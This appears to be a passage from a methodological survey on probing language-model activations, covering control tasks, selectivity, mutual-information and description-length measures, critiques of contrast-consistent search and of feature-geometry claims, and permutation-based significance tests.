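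1. Choose a unit that recurs across examples, such as an entity, a topic, a template or a word.
2. Give each unit one random label, and apply it to every example that contains the unit.
3. Match the label proportions of the real task, counting examples and not units.
4. Keep the same training and test sets.
5. Refit the direction with the same procedure, penalty and search over layers, and score it against the control labels.
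6. Subtract the control score from the real one, and repeat with several random assignments.

Suppose the researcher's 500 examples are sentences about 100 fictional characters, with four training sentences and one test sentence for each character. Sentences about ambitious characters tend to express ambition, so a probe could do well on the concept of ambition by recognizing the character. For the control task, the researcher randomly labels 50 characters positive and 50 negative.

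If sentences about the same character have nearly identical activations, the difference in means in effect compares 50 random points with 50 others. With an effective dimension of 50, the formula from the previous section gives an AUROC of Φ(√(50/50)), or about 0.84. This time the held-out score is as high, because the test sentences are about the same characters. Logistic regression could reach 1, since the activations have far more dimensions than there are characters.

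If the real labels give a held-out AUROC of 0.95, the selectivity of the difference in means is 0.11. Against shuffled sentences, the margin would be 0.45. The smaller figure means that tracking characters could account for much of the direction's score, but it doesn't prove that the direction tracks them.

Choosing the unit is the hardest step. Word identity worked well for part-of-speech tagging because a word is a good predictor of its tag. The two members of a contrast pair, however, normally share a template, so the template can't be used to tell which member is positive. Even a perfect score on random template labels would therefore be no reason to doubt the real result. A better unit is one that differs between the two members. In the ambition pair quoted earlier, one speaker says "I aim" and the other "I need", so the verb would be a sensible choice.

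One way to check whether a control is worth running is to predict the real labels from only the unit that the control labels are tied to. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, and tied the control labels to the last token before the verb. Guessing from that token alone was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common answer. The real probe reached about 93%, and it could have achieved most of that accuracy by recognizing the token, so the control was worth running.

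Researchers can keep examples paired by tossing a coin for each template and, if it lands tails, swapping the positive and negative labels in all of that template's pairs. If the concept shifts activations the same way in every template, no single direction can fit these labels, because a direction that ranks the unswapped pairs correctly will rank the swapped pairs incorrectly. A high control score would mean that the difference between the two sides of a pair depends on the template.

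### When the units do not recur

If no unit appears in both the training and test sets, r is zero and the best expected control accuracy is c, the accuracy of guessing, even for a probe that has memorized the label of every training unit. The control score then doesn't measure the probe's ability to memorize, and selectivity is again just the probe's accuracy on the real task minus chance accuracy.

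*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, may be a case of this. It gave each question in a benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D and retrained its probes with five-fold cross-validation. It attributes any above-chance control accuracy to the probe's capacity. But if each question falls in only one fold, the probe never sees a question's random answer before being tested on it, so more capacity would not help it predict that answer. The reported selectivity of over 25 points for one set of activations would then still show that the real answers are decodable, but it would not rule out memorization of something that recurs across questions.

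An advantage of a split without shared units is that memorizing those units can't raise the real score either. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used such a split to test whether activations contain the number of times a letter occurs in a word. No word (or token, when they probed single tokens) appears in more than one of their training, development and test sets, so they left out control tasks. They also put every word into all their prompt templates, so recognizing the template would not help a probe predict the count.

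Splitting the data only prevents a probe from benefiting from memorization of the units kept separate, such as questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation positive if the model then answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B over 25 tasks. All activations from one question stayed in the same fold, so a probe could not benefit from memorizing questions.

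However, token positions still recur across reasoning chains. Every chain has a tenth token, for example, and activations near the end might be positive more often than those near the start. A control task for position would give each position one random label, shared across all chains. On average, 17% of the LLaMA activations were positive, so about 17% of the control labels should be positive too.

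### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues applied control tasks throughout a model's training, and to a second measurement besides accuracy. They studied Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, two open language models with 24 and 16 layers, at 19 checkpoints between training step 1 and step 143,000. At every layer and checkpoint they trained linear probes for 12 tasks, with three random seeds each for the real and control labels:

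- five regression tasks on how common or predictable a token is, given zero, one or two preceding tokens
- four tasks on syntax, including part of speech and two measures of a word's place in the sentence structure
- three tasks on meaning, which were types of named entity and broad semantic classes of nouns and verbs

They wanted to know when the training objective, predicting the next token, acts on a concept. For each activation they computed the gradient g, the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction loss fastest. The weights of a trained probe define a concept subspace with k dimensions out of d. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the share of the squared gradient inside the subspace is

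π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

A random subspace would contain k/d of it on average. The part-of-speech probe has 16 classes and k = 15, and Pythia-410M has d = 1,024, so the expected share is about 1.5%. Wang and colleagues define Optimization Engagement as

OE = log₂( π / (k/d) )

which is 0 if the share equals the random expectation and 1 if it is twice as large.

A positive value need not have anything to do with the concept. Word identity matters for predicting the next token, so a probe that has memorized random labels for words may also pick out directions with large gradients. This did happen: for named entities and for the noun and verb classes, engagement was positive for the control labels as well as the real ones. Concept Energy is the difference,

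CE = OE(real) − OE(control)

For part of speech in Pythia-410M, its median was 0.38 from step 64 onwards, so the real subspace contained about 1.3 times as much of the gradient as the control subspace.

Up to step 32, Concept Energy was positive in 59% of the combinations of task, layer and checkpoint for Pythia-1B and 55% for Pythia-410M, not far from the 50% expected by chance. From step 64 onwards, the figures were 90% and 87%. Wang and colleagues also compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in selectivity. The peak came earlier in 11 of the 12 tasks for Pythia-410M and in 9 for Pythia-1B. They see this as broad support for the idea that the loss concentrates on a concept before probes can decode it well.

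The ordering is rather sensitive to how the peak is defined. If it is defined as the point at which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated, it comes first in only 4 of the 12 tasks in each model. Almost half of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak. Wang and colleagues caution that the measure describes the geometry of the loss and does not show that the model uses the concept.

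The case for subtracting the control is stronger. Cutting the training data for the part-of-speech probes to between a quarter and a sixty-fourth raised peak engagement to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value, although the model was unchanged. Peak Concept Energy, which subtracts the control, stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its original value. The control probes had less data too, so the subtraction removed most of the distortion.

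Control probes can introduce problems of their own, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the regression targets had averages far from zero, and the optimizer moved the probe's offset too slowly to reach them. The control weights turned towards the average activation to compensate, and the control engagement for three of the tasks rose to between 0.41 and 0.65. Centring the targets brought it close to zero. The control results for part of speech also varied about eight times as much between seeds as the real ones, which is a good reason to average over several random labellings.

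### Selectivity below zero and above the raw score

Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, in both models, for dependency length and dependency depth. Dependency length is the distance and direction from a word to the word it depends on, and depth is the number of dependency links between a word and the root of the sentence. Both vary with context, so "dog" might be one link from the root in one sentence and four in another.

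The random control labels depend only on the word, and the training and test sets share words. As Wang and colleagues explain, a linear probe can easily decode the word's identity from the activation, so the control labels are easier to predict than the real ones. If a probe had 50% accuracy on the real task and 70% on the control, its selectivity would be −20 points.

This does not show that the activations lack information about sentence structure. Selectivity on both tasks rose steadily over training, while the control scores hardly changed. It also does not show that the real score came from memorization, since recognizing a word helps only to a limited extent in finding its depth. This is a milder form of the template problem. Wang and colleagues advise caution when interpreting Concept Energy for such tasks.

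On the five regression tasks, by contrast, selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Wang and colleagues split these data so that no test item, whether a single token, a pair or a triple, occurred in training. The probe therefore had no way to learn a test item's random value.

One might expect an R² of 0 for the control, but it was negative throughout. Suppose the control probe's predictions have the right average but are unrelated to the targets, and that their variance is v times that of the targets. The two variances add up in the squared error, so

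R² = 1 − (1 + v) = −v

and subtracting this adds v to the real score. The best layer of Pythia-1B had an R² of 0.886 for the frequency of single tokens (on a log scale). With v = 0.15, its selectivity would be 1.036, higher than any R² can be. Wang and colleagues did find values above 1 on some of these tasks. The excess measures how erratic the control probe's guesses were, and has nothing to do with the concept.

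The split also doesn't test for memorization of individual tokens, because every pair and triple in the test set is new but all of their tokens occur in the training set. A token's log-probability given the previous two tokens is its log-probability given the previous one plus a term for what the earlier token adds. A probe could predict much of this total from what it had learned about single tokens and pairs. In Pythia-1B, the best R² was 0.764 for the total but only 0.179 for the added term. A control task that assigned each token one random value would have measured how much a probe can gain from memorizing tokens.

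## The information view: success on arbitrary labels also depends on the representation

A probe can recall a word's random label only if the activation identifies the word it came from. A high control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Critics of selectivity argue that researchers should measure how much information about the real label the activations contain, or how much effort it takes to extract, instead of looking for probes that fail on arbitrary labels.

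### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. If T is the label and R is the activation,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe provides an upper bound. If q(t | r) is the probability that the probe gives to label t, the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over new examples estimates a quantity H_q(T | R) that cannot be smaller than H(T | R), so

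I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe brings the lower bound closer to the true value. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe succeeds because the representation encodes a property or because the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the representation.

A model computes its activations from a sentence, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If every sentence also gets different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the two contain exactly the same amount. The same is true of a random network that keeps sentences distinct. Mutual information therefore can't show that one model represents grammar better than another. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest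 that the field should define "ease of extraction" instead, though they don't attempt it themselves.

Supporters of selectivity can accept the theorem too. Hewitt and Liang start from the same fact when they worry that a flexible probe could learn any task. They restrict the probe because they want to know what information is easy to extract, which mutual information doesn't measure.

### Control functions

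Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. Giving each word type one label removes ambiguity, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. The best solution is then a lookup table of the training labels, with no learned parameters. Choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorize badly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

The reply to the last point is that the control task is supposed to measure memorization. If a probe looks up parts of speech in its training labels, its accuracy reflects the annotators' knowledge rather than what the model encodes. The objection about ambiguity is stronger, because if the real labels depend on context and the control labels don't, scores on the two tasks can differ for reasons unrelated to memorization, as they did when selectivity was negative for dependency depth.

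The two sides also disagree about what the same errors show. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often mistook proper nouns ending in -s for plurals, which they saw as a drawback of an unselective probe. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the more accurate probe must mislead less often overall. The MLP and the linear probe were almost equally accurate, so this comparison doesn't support either side much.

As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which keep the real labels and remove information from the representation. Their control function c maps an activation to its word type, and then to a fixed vector for that word. The gain is

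G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = I(T; R | c(R))

or the information about the label that the activation adds to the word. They estimated it for a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits. The best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT's activations and 0.39 with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, for a gain of 0.16 bits. Only five languages had a positive gain, and none exceeded 9% of H(T). For grammatical dependency labels, the gain was positive in every language but reached only about 12%.

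The true gain can't be negative, but the estimate for Turkish parts of speech was −0.13 bits. The probe on BERT's activations was evidently further from optimal than the probe on word vectors, even though each estimate used the best of 50 trained models. The estimates therefore depend on how easily a probe can extract the information, and a small estimated gain may understate what context contributes.

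Control functions can detect some confounds that random labels cannot. Suppose the researcher with 100 fictional characters uses a control function that replaces each activation with the average activation for its character. If these averages predict ambition with an AUROC of 0.93, and the original activations with 0.95, the individual sentence adds very little to the prediction. The word-frequency classifier for the ten emotions served a similar purpose.

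### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring effort by the number of bits that a sender with both the activations and the labels must send for a receiver with only the activations to recover the labels. A label that is easy to predict from the activations takes few bits to send.

In the online version, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without using the activations, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on these labels. Its probabilities let Alice send the next block more cheaply, and they retrain on everything sent so far before each further block. The total is

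L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on all labels up to the end of block i. A probe that needs many examples sends the early blocks inefficiently, so the total is long even if its final accuracy is high. A second version, the variational code, counts the cost of the probe's weights directly.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's default two-layer MLP, a probe with low selectivity. The online code lengths below are in thousands of bits.

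| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Code for real labels | Code for control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real and control labels differs by only 5.6 points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, selectivity is negative, yet the real labels still have the shorter code. Voita and Titov report that code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy did not.

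Hewitt and Liang had already obtained larger gaps with smaller hidden layers and fewer training sentences. Voita and Titov regard both as indirect ways of measuring effort, so the two approaches are more similar than they first appear. Control labels are still needed with description length, because a code of 96,000 bits is hard to interpret without a comparison, and a confound that is easy to extract from the representation would also produce a short code.

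The researcher's 400 training sentences have 400 labels, but the control task makes only one random choice for each of the 100 characters. Describing a random split of 100 characters into two equal groups takes about 96 bits, so no code for the control labels can be shorter than that on average. If the real labels took only 60 bits, the activations would have to predict the labels of characters whose sentences Bob had not yet received. Recognizing characters could not explain those predictions, even if the final accuracy on both tasks were 100%.

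### Control tasks on a random network

The control accuracies in the table fall from layer to layer even though the probe's design stays the same. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed this dependence on the representation more directly in *Probing via Prompting* by running a control task on a random network.

They tested an alternative to the usual probes in which GPT-2 itself produces the label, after a trained prefix of 200 artificial tokens is placed before the text. They compared this with logistic regression and an MLP, on the pretrained GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

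| Network | Method | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Pretrained | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Pretrained | Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random | Logistic regression | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

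Prompting was the worst method by selectivity on the pretrained network but the best by accuracy on the random network, where lower accuracy is better, because it hardly did better than always choosing the most common tag (12.58%). Li and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that control accuracy fell for all three methods on the random network. If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to learn, it should have stayed the same.

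In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, by contrast, the MLP's control accuracy was higher on a network with untrained layers (about 95.5%) than on ELMo's second layer (about 88.2%). These results show that control accuracy depends on the representation, but also that randomizing a network need not lower it. A random network can still give each word a distinctive vector. The low scores in Li and colleagues' experiment could partly reflect training for a single pass over the data.

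This weakens the claim that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. It does not invalidate a comparison of two probes on the same activations, which was Hewitt and Liang's main use of selectivity. The random network is also not a neutral test of prompting, because prompting uses the network's own layers to compute the answer, and resetting those layers disables part of the method.

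### How an irrelevant word became the answer

In a control task, arbitrary labels carry over to new sentences because words recur. They can also carry over if the experimenter inserts something that matches the labels into the text. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) used such insertions to test methods that look for a model's knowledge without using labels.

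The best known of these is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced. It turns each question into a contrast pair, for example by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. It subtracts the average activation of each side, to remove the difference between the two words themselves, and fits a linear probe with outputs p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) between 0 and 1. The probe minimizes

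[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

averaged over the pairs. The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The argument for CCS is that truth satisfies these conditions and few other features of a language model are likely to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any binary feature of the questions can bring both terms of the loss to zero. If h assigns each question 0 or 1 arbitrarily, with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, then the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. They also prove that, once a small asymmetry in the original loss is corrected, for any probe and any chosen classification of the questions, there is another probe with the same loss that produces that classification. These theorems don't show that a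 linear probe can express such functions or that training would find them, so their argument also relies on experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews in pairs of prompts, one stating that the review's sentiment was positive and the other that it was negative. They added the word "Banana" to both prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both prompts for the rest. The unsupervised methods had recovered the sentiment well without these words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. Two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, sorted the reviews mostly by the added word, and CCS did so perfectly from many of its 50 random starting points. The same thing happened when the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice.

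Logistic regression with the real labels worked well throughout, so sentiment was still present in the activations. In a difference in means computed with real labels, the effect of a randomly inserted word would largely average out. The experiment is therefore more of a problem for methods that choose the most prominent direction without labels than for an ordinary concept direction.

### Directions for combinations of features

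It is not obvious how a linear probe could sort pairs by the added word, since both members of a pair end in the same one. Let t be +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let h be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If the activation were just tu + hv, for some vectors u and v, subtracting each side's average would remove tu. Both members would then have the activation hv and get the same probability, which the first term of the loss penalizes. The probe needs a third component:

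x = tu + hv + thw

After the subtraction, the two members of a pair differ by 2hw, so the direction w separates the pairs by the added word. The product th shows whether t and h match, so w is also a direction for their XOR. Truth is the same kind of product. If s is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the statement about the review's sentiment is true when t and s match. CCS can therefore find truth only if such products have directions.

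Informal experiments on Llama-2-13B found directions for seemingly useless combinations of features, like whether "positive" goes with "Banana". The prompts were statements that a city is or is not in a certain country, half of them preceded by "Alice:" and half by "Bob:". Linear probes on the layer-14 activations detected whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, with near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements. After the network's trained weights were shuffled, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the combination did not exceed 75%, which a linear probe can reach by getting three of the four cases right.

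The combination therefore came from training, not from high dimension alone. It may not be universal, since a preliminary attempt with a different model and product reviews also reached only 75%.

There are several possible explanations. Combinations may be useful to the model, because a separate direction for the XOR makes every labelling of the four cases linearly separable, so later layers can read any of them. Combinations may also be a by-product of interference. If the model represents "not" in a slightly but consistently different way when "Alice" is present, the difference creates a component like w. Or the probe may add up weak signals from many other features that happen to correlate with the combination. The reset network is evidence against random processing being enough, but it doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because resetting also destroys useful computation.

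If models represented every possible combination of N features, there would be 2ᴺ − 1 directions. More likely, combinations of many features are weak or absent, because they would be less useful and interference would be less consistent.

### Nonsense concepts with the expected geometry

An arbitrary concept can also reproduce a result even if the network hasn't learned anything. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) proposed that categories form polytopes (shapes with flat sides, such as triangles and tetrahedra) and that hierarchies appear as right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with over 900 concepts.

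In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same analysis on nonsense categories made of unrelated objects and found the same shapes and right angles. Joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The longer version of the paper adds that even a random, untrained matrix of word vectors gives this result.

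The cause is a step called whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In high dimensions, this makes most of them nearly perpendicular. Suppose six words have perpendicular unit vectors a to f, and an invented category contains the first three. If the category's vector is their average, m = (a + b + c)/3, then

m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

so the category is perpendicular to the difference between its member and itself, whatever the words mean. The critique's own example uses the sum a + b + c, for which the product would be −2, but averaging repairs it. Real models have more words than dimensions, so the right angles are only approximate. By the 1/√d rule, cosines between random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are typically about 0.02 in size. Polytopes need no special explanation either, because a random vector in so many dimensions almost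 never lies inside the shape spanned by a few others.

The critique shows that these measurements would have agreed with the proposed theory whether or not it was true. The theory could still be correct, but evidence for it would need angles closer to 90° than chance produces. Nonsense categories and untrained vectors both reproduced the finding, so the finding comes from the method. The XOR combinations were also arbitrary, but the reset network did not represent them, so the XOR directions are evidence about what the trained network contains.

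### Decoding every balanced grouping

Neuroscientists treat success on arbitrary groupings as a property worth measuring. Silvia Bernardi and colleagues (2020; presented at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, 2019) used a measure called shattering dimensionality. To compute it, they divided a set of experimental conditions into two equal groups in every possible way, trained a linear decoder for each grouping, and averaged the accuracies on new trials. Eight conditions have C(8, 4)/2 = 35 such groupings. Most of these correspond to no natural concept, so a high average means that a linear decoder can draw many different distinctions from the representation.

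A second measure, cross-condition generalization, is how well a decoder works in conditions it was not trained on. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains it with the example of a decoder that is trained to distinguish circles from triangles using only red stimuli, then tested on blue ones. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, once the animals had learned the task, a decoder trained to recognize its context with one set of stimuli also worked with another set.

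A small calculation shows how the two measures can disagree. Write the shape as a = ±1 and the colour as b = ±1, and represent each stimulus by the point (a, b, s·ab), where s is the size of the XOR component. Four conditions have three balanced groupings: shape, colour and XOR. Trained only on red stimuli (b = 1), a difference in means for shape points along (1, 0, s). The red stimuli score a(1 + s²) and the blue ones a(1 − s²). Without noise, this gives:

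| XOR component (s) | XOR, trained on all four stimuli | Shape, trained on red and tested on blue | XOR, trained on red and tested on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% at best | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With s = 0.5, a linear decoder can separate all three groupings when it trains on all four stimuli, so accuracy on new trials wouldn't distinguish shape from XOR. Testing on a colour left out of training does distinguish them. An XOR decoder trained on red stimuli gets every blue stimulus wrong, because shape and XOR agree for red stimuli and disagree for blue ones. With s = 1, even the shape decoder performs at chance on the new colour. A richer representation can thus generalize less well. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* found that effective dimension rose and cross-condition generalization fell in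 recordings from the cortex.

The Llama-2-13B experiments look most like the middle row. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" varied much less than either word did. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on statements beginning with "Bob:", but one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it.

Held-out accuracy alone therefore doesn't make a concept direction special if an arbitrary grouping also generalizes to new examples. This is no reason to reject the direction, since the activations can contain both. The researcher studying ambition could train on first-person sentences and test on third-person ones, which would expose a direction that tracks a combination of ambition and grammatical person. The test wouldn't expose a simple but irrelevant feature, so a probe for "Banana" against "Shed" would probably pass it.

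## The statistical-testing view: shuffled labels and random splits as a null distribution

An arbitrary grouping can carry over to new examples because the activations contain it. The statistical-testing view addresses a more basic worry, that a score on a real concept is high by luck or because the procedure inflates every score. The researcher reruns the procedure many times on shuffled labels, where there is nothing to find. These scores form a null distribution, and the researcher checks whether the real score is higher than nearly all of them.

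A textbook formula can sometimes give the null distribution without shuffling. On 100 held-out examples, the accuracy of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of 5 points, so 65% would be three standard deviations above chance. But the formula assumes that the researcher fitted one probe and tested it once on independent examples. Cross-validation, a search over penalties or a mistake in the code can break this assumption, and the effect is often hard to calculate, so shuffling estimates it by simulation.

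Suppose a researcher has 100 examples with 8,192 coordinates each, and keeps the ten coordinates that correlate best with the labels before starting cross-validation. If the coordinates were independent, the best ten would have correlations of about 0.35 even with meaningless labels. A probe combining them would classify roughly 85% of the "held-out" examples correctly, because the selection had already used those examples. The researcher can detect this problem by repeating the selection for every shuffle, since the null scores will then also centre on about 85%. If the researcher instead selects the coordinates once, using the real labels, and shuffles afterwards, the null scores will centre on 50% and the probe's 85% will wrongly look significant.

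### The permutation p-value

The null hypothesis is that the labels have nothing to do with the activations. If s is the real score and B is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as s) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the real labelling. Under the null hypothesis, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. Without the 1s, a researcher whose real score beat all 20 shuffles would report a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth defended this formula in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010).

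| Shuffles (B) | Smallest possible p | Null scores that can reach s while p stays below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 9 |

With 20 shuffles, a single null score that matches or beats the real score by chance raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. Using more shuffles also makes the p-value vary less from one set of shuffles to the next. If the p-value over all possible labellings were 0.04, an estimate from 200 shuffles would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a second set of 200 could easily give 0.03 or 0.06.

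The p-value depends only on how the real score ranks among the null scores. If none of 200 shuffles reaches an AUROC of 0.70, real scores of 0.70 and 0.99 both get p = 1/201. The scores also have to come from held-out data. With 100 training examples in general position in 8,192 dimensions, an unpenalized probe can reach 100% training accuracy on every labelling. If training accuracy were the score, every null score would then equal the real one, and p would be 1.

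### Random concepts in TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method for image classifiers that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues published in 2018, introduced the use of meaningless concepts as a significance test in interpretability. A user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on these images from its activations on random images. The classifier's weight vector is the concept direction. The TCAV score for a class, such as zebras, is the share of zebra images for which a small step along this direction would raise the network's zebra output. A score of 0.5 means that the step lowers the output as often as it raises it.

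Kim and colleagues pointed out that any set of images, even a random one, produces a direction. They therefore trained each concept's direction many times, typically 500, against a different set of random images each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. Their software also trains directions for random concepts and compares their scores with the real concept's scores.

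The comparison with random concepts is the better test. All 500 runs use the same images of stripes, so they aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the "concept" is itself a random set of images and the direction is a difference in means. Each run subtracts the average of a new random set from the same concept average. This shared term makes the directions from any two runs similar, with an expected cosine of about 0.5 if the sets are equally large. The scores therefore tend to fall on the same side of 0.5, and their average over 500 runs can differ reliably from 0.5 even though the concept is meaningless. A researcher can avoid this by treating many random image sets as concepts, running the full procedure on each, and ranking the real concept's average score among theirs.

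### Which units to shuffle

Shuffling gives a fair comparison only if every reshuffled labelling would have been as likely as the real one under the null hypothesis. Statisticians call units that meet this condition exchangeable, but single sentences often don't meet it.

Suppose that in the 500 sentences about 100 fictional characters, each character is ambitious in all five of their sentences or in none. This time the researcher trains on 80 characters and tests on the other 20, ten of them ambitious. If sentences about the same character have nearly identical activations, the 100 test sentences contain little more information than 20 independent ones. An uninformative direction's AUROC then has a standard deviation of 0.132, the value for ten positives and ten negatives. Shuffling the labels of single sentences would instead give 0.058, the value for fifty positives and fifty negatives.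 An AUROC of 0.65 is 2.6 standard deviations above chance on this narrower distribution, but only 1.1 on the wider one. The researcher gets the wider distribution, which is the correct one here, by shuffling labels between characters and keeping each character's five sentences under the same label.

If the same characters appear in both sets, shuffling characters gives a version of the control task. The null scores then centre on about 0.84 for a difference in means with an effective dimension of 50, as calculated earlier. The researcher is now testing whether 0.95 is unusually high for a procedure that can recognize characters. This requires the spread of the null scores around 0.84, as well as the difference between 0.95 and 0.84 that the selectivity view uses.

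Neighbouring positions in a sequence cause the same problem. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave language models symbols generated by hidden Markov models. An unobserved state changes from step to step, and determines how likely each symbol is. In some of their settings, the state's correlation with its earlier values shrinks by a factor of only 0.9 per step. Suppose that some feature of the activations persists equally long but is unrelated to the state. By a standard result on time series, the standard deviation of the correlation between them is

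√[(1 + 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²)] ≈ 3.1

times as large as it would be for independent positions. A researcher who shuffled single positions would get a null distribution that is about three times too narrow. Dai and colleagues' sequences are independent of each other, though, so whole sequences are exchangeable.

A researcher can shuffle whole sequences by giving each one the labels of another. Suppose the task is tracking how deeply brackets are nested, as in one experiment in *Refit the Probe*. The first bracket has to open, and every bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is odd at odd positions and even at even positions. The shuffled labels follow the same pattern, so a probe could beat chance on them just by recognizing the position. This makes the null harder to beat, since the real probe has to do better than position alone allows. Shuffling single positions would destroy the pattern,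 and the real probe would get credit for recognizing position.

### Repeating the whole procedure

For a concept direction, the test has five steps:

1. Decide on the score, the layers and the penalties before looking at any results.
2. Shuffle the labels among exchangeable units, and leave the activations where they are.
3. Repeat everything that uses labels, including the choice of coordinates, penalty and layer.
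4. Score the refitted direction on held-out examples, using their shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times, and compute p.

If the real result comes from the best layer, each null score should come from the best layer for its own shuffle. The researcher applies the same shuffled labels at every layer, so neighbouring layers are as similar in the shuffled runs as in the real one. The researcher then doesn't have to guess how many independent layers the search is equivalent to.

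The researcher can save computing by reusing the same inner products in every shuffle. The difference-in-means direction is a weighted sum of the training activations, and so is the direction from logistic regression with a squared penalty. Either probe's scores therefore depend on the activations only through the inner products between pairs of examples. For 400 examples, these form a 400 × 400 table, which the researcher can compute once per layer.

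### Swapping sides and splitting prompts

Randomly swapping sides within each contrast pair gives the random-split pairs defined earlier, with one member of every pair on each side. A free split of 200 pairs instead divides all 400 prompts at random into two groups of 200, so about half the pairs have both members on the same side.

The effect on the null distribution can be large. Write each activation as a part that both members of the pair share, such as the topic and template, plus a part of its own. Let Σₛ and Σₒ be the covariances of the shared parts and the own parts. If the concept has no effect, the difference in means over n pairs has covariance

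2Σₒ/n after swapping within pairs, and 2(Σₛ + Σₒ)/n after a free split.

The shared part also cancels in the real analysis, so only the smaller covariance matches the chance variation in the real direction. If topics and templates account for three quarters of the total variance, the directions from free splits will typically be twice as long as those from swaps. If the test statistic is the length of the difference in means, a researcher who compares it with free splits could miss a real effect.

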